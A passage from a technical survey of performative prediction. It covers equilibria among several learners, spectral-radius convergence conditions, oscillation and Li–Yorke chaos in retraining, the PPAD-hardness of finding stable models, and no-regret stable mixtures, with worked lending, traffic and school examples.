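| Chen and Huang | Only the value of each policy it tries | Two nearby policies for every random direction |
| Basu and colleagues | How rewards and transitions change with the policy | The current policy |
| Chen and colleagues | Which features people can change, and what they see of the policy | The current policy, after several rounds of data collection |

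The behavior model covers one decision per person, so it does not replace the other two methods when today's action affects next month's state. It also leaves out competition between applicants. If the lender can make only a fixed number of loans, the threshold score for getting a loan rises as more people improve their scores. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (2022) handles this by splitting the gradient into a model gradient, for the effect of the scoring rule on scores and behavior, and an equilibrium gradient, for the rule's effect through the threshold.

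## When do several learners sharing a population reach equilibrium?

A borrower who closes accounts to suit one lender's model looks different to every other lender too. Each lender's data then depend on models it doesn't control, and when one lender retrains, the others may have to retrain too. Farina and Perdomo give navigation apps as another example, because travel times depend on the routes that all the apps recommend.

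*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) models this as a game between n learners. Learner i deploys a model θᵢ and draws its data from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on all the learners' models. The paper assumes that the learners can see each other's models, because people could not respond to secret models.

### Stable and Nash equilibria

In a stable equilibrium, each learner has the best model for its current data, taking those data as given. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can lower its loss by changing its model, even accounting for how the change would affect its own data. With only one learner, these are the stable and optimal models defined earlier. The direct term of every learner's gradient is zero at a stable equilibrium, while the direct and influence terms sum to zero at a Nash equilibrium.

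A small version of a pricing game from Narang and colleagues shows the difference. Two lenders choose profit margins θ₁ and θ₂. Demand for lender 1's loans is

z₁ = 1 − 0.4θ₁ + 0.3θ₂,

and demand for lender 2's loans has the same form with the lenders swapped. Each lender minimises −zᵢθᵢ + θᵢ²/2, which is its revenue with a minus sign plus a penalty on high margins.

A lender that simply retrains treats demand as fixed and sets θᵢ = zᵢ. If both lenders do this, starting from 0, their margins go to 1, then 0.9, then 0.91, and settle at 0.909. A lender that accounts for the customers a higher margin drives away sets θᵢ = zᵢ/1.4. If both do, their margins settle at 0.667. The table gives each lender's revenue minus the penalty, with lender 1 first.

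| | Lender 2 retrains | Lender 2 counts its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 retrains | 0.413, 0.413 | 0.373, 0.440 |
| Lender 1 counts its influence | 0.440, 0.373 | 0.400, 0.400 |

Each lender earns more by accounting for its influence on the population, whatever the other lender does. But when both do so, both earn less than if they had both just retrained, because each lowers its margin without considering the customers the other loses. Borrowers benefit from the lower margins. Learners can therefore earn less at a Nash equilibrium than at a stable one.

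Narang and colleagues leave open how the Nash and stable equilibria compare in general. They simulated Uber and Lyft setting prices at 11 locations in Boston and scored the companies on their combined revenue minus a small penalty. At the Nash equilibrium, this score was 89.9% of the best joint score, compared with 82.9% at the stable equilibrium. They took base demand from real rides but modeled the response to prices with a rule of thumb that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%.

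They also simulated companies that ignored some of these effects. When one company ignored every effect of prices on demand, its better-informed rival earned more than at the Nash equilibrium, as in the table. When a company ignored only its rival's effect on demand, both earned less than at the Nash equilibrium.

### When retraining converges

Let εᵢ be the most that learner i's data can move per unit change in the full list of models, and let ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/mᵢ be that learner's feedback strength. If each learner's loss depends only on its own model and data, simultaneous retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium whenever

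√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

The proof extends the argument for one learner. If two lists of models are a distance d apart, learner i's best responses to them are at most ρᵢd apart. The two new lists are made up of these best responses, so the distance between them is at most d times the square root above. In the pricing example, β = m = 1 and each εᵢ is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so the square root is about 0.71 and the condition holds.

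Every extra learner adds a term to the sum. If each has a feedback strength of 0.5, three learners give a combined value of 0.87 and four give exactly 1, at which point the guarantee no longer holds. With 100 equally strong learners, the guarantee holds only if each has a feedback strength below 0.1.

Learners can also take gradient steps instead of retraining fully. Narang and colleagues prove that learners taking one exact gradient step per round converge to the equilibrium if the combined strength is below 1/(2 + √2), about 0.29. With small enough steps on sampled data, learners approach the equilibrium, up to sampling noise, for any combined strength below 1.

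Outside these conditions, several learners may never settle, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work in which the learners become chaotic. Farina and Perdomo show that learners with low regret still reach a weaker kind of stability, which holds on average over their past models.

### When learners can find a Nash equilibrium

To find a Nash equilibrium, each learner follows the full gradient of its own loss, including the influence term. These steps can fail to reach an equilibrium even when every learner's own problem is convex, because one learner's step changes the best step for the others.

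Narang and colleagues therefore require the game to be strongly monotone. Let H(θ) list every learner's gradient with respect to its own model. The game is strongly monotone if, for some c > 0 and every pair of lists θ and θ′,

(H(θ) − H(θ′)) · (θ − θ′) ≥ c‖θ − θ′‖².

For a single learner, this condition is strong convexity. It guarantees that when each learner takes small steps down its own gradient, the whole list of models moves closer to a unique equilibrium. In the pricing example, lender 1's gradient is −1 + 1.8θ₁ − 0.3θ₂, and the condition holds with c = 1.5. If the coefficient 0.3 were larger than 1.8, each lender would respond to a rise in the other's margin by raising its own even more, and the condition would fail.

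A sufficient condition is that the combined feedback strength is below ½ and that the influence terms are monotone when the models inside the loss are held fixed. The limit is ½ instead of 1 because feedback can weaken the curvature through both the direct terms and the influence terms. For example, if two forecasters' predictions affect an election, each forecaster chooses a single number, and both affect their own data equally strongly, then the influence terms are monotone as long as neither forecaster's data respond more strongly to the rival's prediction than to the forecaster's own. The pricing example has a combined strength of 0.71 and is still strongly monotone, so the limit of ½ is stricter than necessary there.

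The methods differ in what learners must know about their influence. In the table, d is the total number of parameters and x is the target for the expected squared distance from the equilibrium.

| Method | Equilibrium | What each learner uses | Samples, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient steps | Stable | Its current data | 1/x |
| Derivative-free steps | Nash | Its loss under randomly perturbed models | d²/x² |
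| Full gradient steps | Nash | The known effect of its own model on its data | 1/x |
| Adaptive gradient steps | Nash | An estimate of that effect | d/x |

The adaptive method assumes that data shift linearly with the models. Each round, the learners collect data under their current models and again after adding random noise to those models. They estimate their influence on the data from the difference and use the estimate in their next gradient step. In the ride-share simulation, this was almost as fast as a method given that influence in advance.

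### The reflexivity matrix

A single combined strength does not show which learners affect each other. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, keep that information in a reflexivity matrix Γ with entries

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/mᵢ,

where aᵢⱼ is the most that learner i's gradient can change per unit change in learner j's model. Each entry limits how far learner j can move learner i's best response. The diagonal entries are the learners' effects on themselves, so with one learner Γ is just the feedback strength ρ.

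Retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it gives the long-run growth rate when the matrix is applied repeatedly. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two starting lists of models and record how far apart they are for each learner. After one round of retraining, these distances are at most Γ times their previous values.
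2. After t rounds they are at most Γᵗ times the original distances, and Γᵗ shrinks to zero when the spectral radius is below 1.
3. Some individual distances may grow at first. But there are positive weights qᵢ for which the largest value of (distance for learner i)/qᵢ shrinks by a fixed factor every round, so retraining is a contraction in this weighted distance.

Suppose a one-unit change in a large bank's model moves a small lender's best response by up to 2, while a one-unit change in the small lender's model moves the bank's by only 0.2. If both models start 1 away from equilibrium, the small lender's distance can go from 1 to 2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.16. The weighted distance is the larger of the two distances after dividing the small lender's by about 3.16 and the bank's by 1. It falls from 1 to 0.63, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.16.

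In a ring of four learners, suppose each is affected only by the next one, with strength 0.6. Narang and colleagues' condition fails because √(4 × 0.6²) = 1.2 is above 1, but retraining still converges because the spectral radius is 0.6. If one learner's model is off by 1, its neighbor's next model is off by 0.6, and the error has shrunk to 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 by the time it gets back to the first learner. A ring of 100 learners would also have a spectral radius of 0.6, although Narang and colleagues' condition would give 6.

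If four learners instead each respond to all four models, including their own, with strength 0.3, the older condition again gives 1.2, but the spectral radius is now 1.2 too. If all the responses are positive, their effects add up in every round, and repeated retraining can diverge.

Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated 100 learners with random links between about 15% of the possible pairs. The models approached equilibrium at spectral radii of 0.5 and 0.99 and moved away from it at 1.01 and 1.5. Convergence slowed sharply as the radius approached 1, as it does for a single learner when ρ is close to 1.

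### What the lower bound covers

Mahrous and Di Pietro describe a spectral radius of 1 as a phase transition, partly because of a lower bound that they prove above it. The bound concerns one constructed family of systems. Each learner chooses a single number and has half the squared error as its loss. Together they observe

y = νΔv + (1 + s)(v · θ)v + noise.

Here v is a fixed unit vector with no negative entries, Δ is the size of a hidden signal, and ν is its unknown sign, +1 or −1. The spectral radius is 1 + s, with s between 0 and 1, and the noise in each learner's observation has variance 8Δ²/s.

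The equilibria for the two signs are on opposite sides of zero, and the noise makes the signs hard to tell apart. For up to 1/(2s) rounds, any learning method has an expected excess loss of at least about 0.19Δ² per round, averaged over the two signs. This is true even if the learners share all their observations. At s = 0.01, the bound holds for up to 50 rounds, and the standard deviation of the noise is about 28 times Δ.

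So, as Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge, the result does not show that every system with a spectral radius above 1 is impossible to learn. It also does not show that the loss keeps growing after 1/(2s) rounds, and it does not distinguish systems above the threshold from systems below it. The same proof works with 1 − s in place of 1 + s, because the equilibria are just as far apart and the signs are just as hard to distinguish. This does not contradict the convergence theorem, which assumes that learners observe their data distributions without noise.

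### Networks and consensus

Γ contains only the sizes of the learners' effects, not their signs, so it can't be used to tell when two learners' effects cancel. Suppose each of two learners raises its own outcome by 0.6 per unit, learner 2 also raises learner 1's by 0.6, and learner 1 lowers learner 2's by 0.6. Γ has a spectral radius of 1.2, but the same matrix with the minus sign included has a spectral radius of 0.85, so retraining converges.

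If best responses are linear, this signed matrix gives an exact test, because each round of retraining multiplies the distances by the same matrix. Wang, Yau and Wai (2023) studied such a case in *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games*, with squared error and networks that contain several kinds of link. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, the spectral condition in that paper is necessary and sufficient, but only for that model. The condition on Γ also covers other strongly convex losses.

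Learners may also cooperate, as in *Multi-Agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022), where they try to agree on a common model. Mahrous and Di Pietro list the paper's convergence condition among those that use a single combined number.

Sharing a model can let learners reach equilibrium even when one of them would diverge alone. In a simple example, four lenders fit one shared model θ to their pooled data by squared error, and the outcome in population i is 1 + εᵢθ. Three populations have ε = 0.5 and one has ε = 1.5. Retraining on the last population alone would diverge, but retraining on the pooled data converges to θ = 4 because the average ε is 0.75, which is below 1. This stable model is wrong for every population, since it predicts 4 when the outcome is 3 in three populations and 7 in the other.

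### Measuring sensitivity while retraining

Γ is hard to measure, partly because a recession can make one lender retrain and change another lender's applicants at the same time.

In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) have each learner measure how much its gradient changed after each round, divide this by how far all the models moved, and keep the largest ratio so far. This avoids estimating the movement of the data and the smoothness of the loss separately. The learners then add a quadratic penalty large enough to make the curvature 2.1 times the combined ratio.

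The theorem requires a finite bound on the gradient's sensitivity throughout the region that retraining covers, so the "arbitrary" in the title does not include cases where a tiny change in a model can make the gradient jump. The algorithm also measures the response only along the steps it takes, and the response may be stronger elsewhere in that region.

The penalty also changes the equilibrium. With one learner, squared error and an outcome of 1 + 2θ, ordinary retraining diverges, but the penalty makes it converge to θ = 0.45, where the outcome is 1.91. The resulting model is stable for the penalized loss but predicts badly.

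In Zhong and colleagues' ride-share simulation, their method, which adds the penalty, earned more than ordinary retraining. Total revenue was $228,348 versus $207,515 at the weakest response they tested, and $214,854 versus $49,624 at the strongest. In a simulation of two competing forecasters, their method had a total error of 0.027, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for ordinary retraining. Its error was the same to four decimal places at all four strengths of response, perhaps because the penalty kept the models too small to change the data much.

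### Markov potential games

Several reinforcement learners can also share one environment. In a Markov game, all the agents' actions affect the next state and everyone's rewards. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which deploying the agents' joint policy also changes the transition probabilities and reward functions. At a stable equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy in the game that the current joint policy produces.

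They study potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's expected reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. If all agents receive the same reward, for example, its expected discounted total is a potential.

Sahitaj and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment has finite sensitivities ε_r and ε_p, measured here per unit change in the joint policy. It is also an approximate Nash equilibrium. Per unit change in its policy, an agent that counts its influence can gain at most

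g = (ε_r + γε_p√S/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ),

where S is the number of states. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0.001, g is about 0.38. Switching from one action to another in every state is a change of about 4.5, so the gain is at most 1.7, when total rewards can be as high as 10.

The guarantees for finding such an equilibrium depend on the algorithm. With independent policy gradient steps, the bound on the average remaining gain includes a term that does not shrink with more training. In this example, with two agents and two actions each, that term exceeds five million, ignoring constants, so the bound is uninformative.

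Natural policy gradient avoids this. Each agent multiplies an action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's advantage, and the bound then falls to zero in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Even if both agents always give their best action a probability of at least ½ and every policy visits all states equally, it still takes about 120,000 rounds to guarantee an average gain below 1. The bound also implies only that some policy along the way is close to stable, not necessarily the last one.

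Sahitaj and colleagues tested these methods on a congestion game and a distancing game, in which agents try to keep a safe distance from each other. Stronger performative effects slowed convergence. When the environment replaced 15% of the agents' actions in the distancing game, policy gradient reached a region of near-stable policies but sometimes kept oscillating within it. Natural policy gradient usually converged faster.

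Mandal shows why the potential matters, using a two-player game with no performative effects, so its rules never change. Player 1 has to survive ten steps by choosing between two actions, and player 2 decides which one is safe. The other action is fatal half the time. Suppose player 2 flips a coin at the start to pick the safe action and keeps it the same throughout, while player 1 chooses at random at each step. Player 1 then survives 5.6% of the time. Changing the choice at a single step doesn't help, because the gain if the coin lands one way cancels the loss if it lands the other way. But always choosing the same action raises survival to 50%. Learners that check only single-step changes could therefore stop at the random policy.

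## Why does retraining sometimes oscillate or become chaotic?

Feedback strength measures how strongly the data react to a model, but not in which direction. The direction determines how retraining behaves when it fails to converge, and whether smaller updates can help.

Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay θ on a road, compared with a normal day, and the actual delay is

y = a + bθ.

If drivers avoid roads with long predicted delays, b is negative. It is positive when a prediction helps make itself true. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, so people watch them for longer.

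As in the earlier one-parameter example, retraining with squared loss replaces θ with a + bθ. The stable model is a/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b. With a = 1 and a start at 0:

| b | Successive models | Stable model | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 | Steady approach |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, … | 0.67 | Damped oscillation |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, … | 0.4 | Growing oscillation |
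| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, … | −2 | Runaway |

The feedback strength ρ is the absolute value of b, so it is 1.5 in both of the last two rows. At b = −1.5, each update moves the app towards the stable model but overshoots it, while at b = 1.5, each update moves the app further away.

### Smaller updates

A cautious app could move only a fraction η of the way to the last outcome:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + η(a + bθₜ)

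The stable model stays the same, but the multiplier changes from b to 1 − η(1 − b). With η = 0.5 and b = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and the models go 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and settle at 0.4. With the same η and b = 1.5, the multiplier is 1.25, and the models go 0, 0.5, 1.125, 1.906 and keep growing.

For any b below 1, the app converges if η is less than 2/(1 − b). For b above 1, the multiplier is above 1 however small η is. A small enough η therefore prevents the instability caused by overreaction, but only slows the divergence caused by self-reinforcement.

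A penalty on large predictions can keep retraining from diverging, but it reduces accuracy, as an earlier example showed. Hardt shows that adding wθ² to the squared loss changes the multiplier of full retraining to b/(1 + w).

If people respond differently to different predictions, an η small enough to stabilize some predictions can slow convergence for others. Suppose b is −9 on some roads and 0.9 on others, and the app fits each road separately. An η of 0.1 changes the multiplier on the first group from −9 to 0, but raises it on the second from 0.9 to 0.99. Cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 on the second group then takes 688 rounds instead of 66.

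### Populations that average over past models

Under the geometric decay described earlier, drivers in effect respond to a running average of past predictions,

φₜ = (1 − δ)φₜ₋₁ + δθₜ,

and the outcome is a + bφₜ. If the app retrains fully, the next prediction is a + bφₜ, so

φₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)φₜ + δ(a + bφₜ).

This is the partial update again, with δ in place of η. An app that retrains fully at b = −1.5 will converge if δ = 0.5, because the drivers supply the caution that the app lacks. (Memory that adds old responses to new ones, as in the earlier example with growing models, has the opposite effect.)

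Delay without averaging doesn't help retraining converge. If all drivers respond to the previous model instead of the current one, the odd-numbered and even-numbered models form two separate loops, each with multiplier b. But if k equal groups respond to the last k models, one group to each, retraining converges for any b between −k and 1.

### Forecasters in laboratory markets

Economists have built similar loops in the laboratory. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, replaced the human participants in one such experiment with the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six forecasters predicted a price for 50 rounds, and their average forecast f determined the actual price, apart from a little noise. The price was (20/21)(f + 3) in one market and (20/21)(123 − f) in the other. Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60, but b = 0.95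 in the first and b = −0.95 in the second.

Full retraining would approach 60 equally slowly in both markets. With enough memory and randomness, the language models instead converged quickly under negative feedback, with some oscillation, and more slowly under positive feedback. Human participants had shown the same difference. Partial updates would also produce this difference, because at η = 0.7 the multiplier is −0.37 under negative feedback and 0.97 under positive feedback.

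People can also make a loop less stable by following trends. In *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab* (Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues, 2025), groups of six people forecast two linked prices in a system whose leading eigenvalue corresponds to b. When the eigenvalue was 0.7, prices stayed within about 5% of equilibrium on average after the first ten rounds. When it was 0.95, they oscillated persistently, with an average deviation of 219%, although simple retraining would converge in both cases.

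In the scalar loop, trend-following matters more at b = 0.95 than at b = 0.7. Suppose each forecast is the last outcome plus the last change in the outcome. The forecasts then oscillate even though b is positive. The size of the swings is multiplied by √b each round, so they halve in about 4 rounds at b = 0.7 and about 27 at b = 0.95. If forecasters add more than 1/b times the last change, the swings grow.

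In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in a positive-feedback market with b = 0.95. Some settled on the equilibrium price of 60, while others formed bubbles, defined as prices above 300 for at least three rounds. So a market's stability can depend on the forecasting rule even when b is the same.

### Several learners predicting one outcome

Now suppose n apps predict the same delay, and each pushes it down with weight 0.3:

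y = a − 0.3(θ₁ + … + θₙ)

All the apps fit the same outcome, so they have identical models after one round of full retraining. From then on the multiplier is −0.3n. It is −0.9 for three apps, which converge, and −1.2 for four, which do not. (This agrees with the spectral-radius threshold, since the reflexivity matrix here has a spectral radius of 0.3n.)

With partial updates of size η, the multiplier is 1 − η(1 + 0.3n). At η = 0.5, nine apps converge, but ten can oscillate forever. At η = 0.1, up to 63 apps converge. If apps keep joining and each has the same influence, any fixed η eventually becomes too large for convergence.

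In this linear loop, the oscillations grow without limit. Restricting the model's parameters to a fixed range keeps the oscillations bounded and makes more complicated behavior possible.

### Piliouras and Yu's model

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study n learners who predict the same outcome from a list of features x. The outcome is

y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ) · x + noise,

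where θ₀ describes how the features would affect the outcome if nobody's predictions had any influence. The weight λᵢ is positive and measures learner i's influence. The sum of these weights, L, is the collective influence. The features themselves do not react.

Each learner uses a linear model with squared loss. The model's feature weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Stable and optimal models usually differ, but in this setting the stable models also minimize the learners' total loss.

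Piliouras and Yu illustrate the model with hedge funds, whose capital determines how much they move a price. But the minus signs in the model's equation make the outcome move against the predictions, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat speculative markets as a case of positive feedback. Traffic, or crops that farmers plant in response to price forecasts, would fit the equation better.

The learners update their models with exponentiated gradient steps. Each round, a learner computes the gradient gₖ of its loss with respect to each weight k, holding the current data fixed. It then multiplies each weight k by exp(−ηgₖ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

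### Convergence at small learning rates

Piliouras and Yu prove that if the influences stay fixed and every learning rate is small enough, the learners converge exactly to the stable models. The learners may have different rates, as long as the ratio between the largest and smallest stays bounded, and they may start anywhere that gives every feature some weight. The theorem also assumes that no feature is redundant and excludes some borderline cases.

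The proof approximates the updates by a smooth path in continuous time. A convex function of all the models, called a potential, decreases along this path until it reaches its minimum at the stable models. With small learning rates, the actual updates stay close enough to the path to get near the stable models too. The approximation error then shrinks as the updates do, so the learners can converge without lowering their learning rates over time.

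### From convergence to cycles

With two features, one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes a whole model. If all learners start with the same model and use the same learning rate, they stay identical, and

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ / (pₜ + (1 − pₜ) exp(u(pₜ − v))).

Here v is the stable weight and u = 2η(1 + L)E[(x₁ − x₂)²], so u grows with the learning rate and the collective influence. When the weight is close to v, each round multiplies the weight's distance from v by 1 − uv(1 − v).

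In their simulations, E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 10 and v = 0.7. With η = 0.05, the multiplier is 1 − 0.21(1 + L), which is the scalar loop with b = −L and a partial update of 0.21. The formula gives these results from a start of p = 0.2:

| L | Multiplier near v | Later values of p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.26 | Settle at 0.7 |
| 10 | −1.31 | Approach a cycle between about 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 14 | −2.15 | 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472, … |

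Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, had found the same formula for drivers choosing between two roads. Drivers on the crowded road have a reason to switch, but if too many switch at once, the other road becomes crowded.

They also proved that the long-run average of p is exactly v, even when p never settles. Each round changes the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by −u(p − v). Since the log odds stay within fixed limits, the deviations from v must average to zero over time. At L = 10, the cycle raises the mean squared error by about 19% compared with the stable model, but an operator who checked only the average weight would not notice.

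### How chaos appears

Piliouras and Yu use a definition of chaos named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that, for any two different points p₀ and p₀′ in the set,

lim inf |pₜ − pₜ′| = 0 and lim sup |pₜ − pₜ′| > 0.

The two sequences come arbitrarily close to each other infinitely often, but they also keep moving apart again by at least some fixed distance.

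The theorem covers the case of two features and the same learning rate for all learners. For any fixed rate, however small, the system is chaotic once L is large enough. L can be large because a few learners have a lot of influence or because many learners each have a little.

The proof looks for a weight that rises in the first round but is below its starting value after three rounds:

1. Label the features so that v is below ½ when L is large. Choose a starting weight between v/2 and v from which the next update overshoots to 1 − 1/u, close to 1.
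2. The following update overcorrects, and the weight drops to at most u·exp(−u(3/4 − v/2)).
3. The third update can multiply the weight by at most exp(uv). Because v is below ½, this is not enough to undo the drop. The weight is now at most u·exp(−(3u/2)(½ − v)), which approaches 0 as u grows, so for large L it is below its starting value.
4. A known theorem turns this pattern into a cycle that repeats every three rounds. Li and Yorke had proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length and is chaotic.

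For example, in the simulated setting with η = 0.05 and L = 19, the weight on the second feature can go from 0.053 to 0.887 to 0.00006 to 0.025, while its stable value is 0.3. Three-round cycles appear in this setting only from about L = 17, so this proof does not cover the simulation at L = 14. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so irregular behavior can begin at smaller L.

### Simulations with noisy gradients

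Piliouras and Yu ran their simulations for 100 rounds. With small enough learning rates, p converged to 0.7. At L = 14 and η = 0.05, both p and the loss fluctuated irregularly.

They then had the learner estimate its gradient from 10 or 100 samples per round instead of the whole distribution. The cases that had converged still converged, and the irregular case stayed irregular, so noise did not remove the instability. A noisy run alone cannot show chaos, though, because noise also makes a sequence irregular.

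### How far the result depends on the model and update rule

The proof works only if v approaches a value other than ½ as L grows, a condition the theorem omits. The condition matters because, as Chotibut and colleagues show, when v is exactly ½, p either converges or, from almost every start, approaches a cycle of two values. For instance, v is ½ if the two features are independent with equal variances and θ₀ is 0.

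Even under Li–Yorke chaos, a typical starting point may still lead to a regular cycle. Chotibut and colleagues find that attracting cycles of various lengths appear and disappear as u grows.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that chaos can arise when a large population chooses between two roads, even if people start with different habits and learn at different rates. They also proved that the population converges when everyone learns slowly enough.

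The update rule matters more. If the learners in the two-feature model retrained fully, the next weight would be v − L(p − v), cut off at 0 and 1. At L = 14 the weight would soon alternate between 0 and 1. It could never become chaotic, because raising the current weight never raises the next one, and a continuous map with this property has no cycles longer than two rounds. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three learning rules that behave identically in continuous time and finds that they can behave very differently in discrete steps. According to *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023), a rule that discounts past experience can avoid chaos.

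The requirement that weights add up to 1 also affects the simulations. In these, θ₀ is 0, so the outcome is −L times the prediction, plus noise with variance 1. A model with all weights at 0 would be stable and have a mean squared error of 1, but the requirement excludes it. The best model that meets the requirement has a mean squared error of about 474 at L = 14, and its predictions move in the opposite direction to the outcome.

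## What can be guaranteed when a model's influence is strong?

Retraining can cycle or become chaotic even when a stable model exists, and in the worst case there is probably no efficient method for finding that model. The learner can get a different kind of guarantee by choosing at random among several models instead of committing to one.

### Why a single stable model is hard to find

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Both problems are PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. The standard example is a finite network of one-way roads where each junction has at most one road in and one road out. Given a junction where a route begins, the task is to find a junction where some route ends. The route must end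 somewhere, but it may pass through more junctions than any computer could visit, and no known shortcut always works. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for all the others.

The proof hides an arbitrary fixed-point problem inside a retraining problem. Suppose the loss is ½‖θ‖² − θ·z and the outcome is z = g(θ), where g turns allowed models into allowed models. The best fit to z is z itself, so retraining replaces θ with g(θ), and a stable model is one that g leaves unchanged. Now take a map F whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

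g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λF(θ).

This g has the same fixed points as F. But when λ is small, g barely moves anything, and its sensitivity is at most 1 + λL, where L limits how fast F changes. A feedback strength just above 1 is therefore enough to contain the hard problem, although the learner needs a more precise answer as λ shrinks. For a tolerance of 0.001, there are hard cases with ρ no higher than about 1.07. (Efficient methods do exist in a narrow range above 1, if the tolerance is large compared with ρ − 1.)

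Hard cases exist even when the loss is quadratic, the outcome is a linear function of the model plus a constant, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. The learner could solve a system of linear equations if the parameters had no limits, but with limits it has to work out which parameters end up at one. With 50 parameters, each at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, there are about 7 × 10²³ combinations.

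Anagnostides and colleagues also give a bound that does not assume that PPAD is hard. If a method can only propose models and observe what retraining would turn them into, then in the worst case the number of proposals it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A particular lender's problem may be much easier.

### From regret to stable mixtures

Randomizing avoids these obstacles, through an idea from online learning. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model judged on the same data:

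Regret = Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min_θ Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero over time whatever data arrive, even if the data depend on its own models. Gradient descent with shrinking steps has this property if the loss is convex and the models and gradients are bounded. Refitting to all past data every round also has it if the loss is strongly convex.

A stable mixture is a random choice among models such that no single model would have had lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. In symbols, a mixture μ is stable if

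E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] for every θ′,

where θ comes from μ and z from D(θ). If the best rival θ′ beats the mixture by at most x, the mixture is stable to within x.

Farina and Perdomo proved that when a no-regret learner deploys θ₁, …, θ_T, choosing one of these models uniformly at random gives a mixture that is stable to within Regret/T. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix a rival θ′. The mixture's excess loss over θ′ is the average, over all rounds, of the expected value of ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′) for data from D(θₜ).
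2. In round t, the learner saw a sample zₜ from D(θₜ), having committed to θₜ before the sample arrived. The observed difference ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ′) is therefore correct on average, given everything that happened before. The errors form what probability theorists call a martingale difference sequence, and their sum has mean zero.
3. By definition, the observed differences add up to at most the regret. Dividing by T gives the result.

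The argument doesn't restrict how the data depend on the model, so the distribution map can jump and ρ can be any size. But it does require the rival to be fixed before the samples arrive. A second version of the result holds with high probability against all rivals at once, but it adds an error that shrinks only like 1/√T.

### The alternating example

In the earlier example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, the outcome is 0 if θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise. The retrained model has a loss of 1 every round, while θ = ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same data. Regret therefore grows by ¾ per round, so the theorem does not apply.

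Suppose the learner instead fits all past outcomes by setting θ to their average. Its models are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571 and so on. The outcomes still alternate, but the models approach ½ and the loss approaches ¼, the lowest possible performative risk. After 100 rounds, the mixture is stable to within about 0.025, compared with 0.056 from the general bound.

About half of these models are exactly ½ and the rest are slightly above it, and the mixture needs both kinds. If all of them were at or below ½, every outcome would be 1, and a rival model of 1 would fit perfectly. The paper's formula puts them all at or below ½, which appears to be an error. No mixture is exactly stable here, but an equal mix of 0.5 and 0.51 is stable to within about 0.005, and pairs with a smaller gap are closer to stable.

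The theorem assumes that people respond to the model the learner draws, not to the mixture as a whole. If the outcome depended on the average θ in the mixture, it would always be 0 or always be 1, and randomizing would not help.

### Cutoffs in Wisconsin schools

Farina and Perdomo's Wisconsin example comes from a system that the state ran from 2012 to 2023 to predict which middle school students would fail to graduate from high school on time. Suppose some students have an 80% chance of graduating without extra help and 85% with it, and the school helps anyone with a predicted chance of 82% or less. No single prediction can be right for these students, because any prediction of 82% or less gets them help and makes the true figure 85%, while any higher prediction leaves them without help and makes it 80%.

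A nearly stable mixture would predict 82% for two-fifths of these students and slightly more than 82% for the others. Overall, 82% would graduate, so the predictions would be about right on average. But these similar students would get help at random, and fewer would graduate than if the school helped them all.

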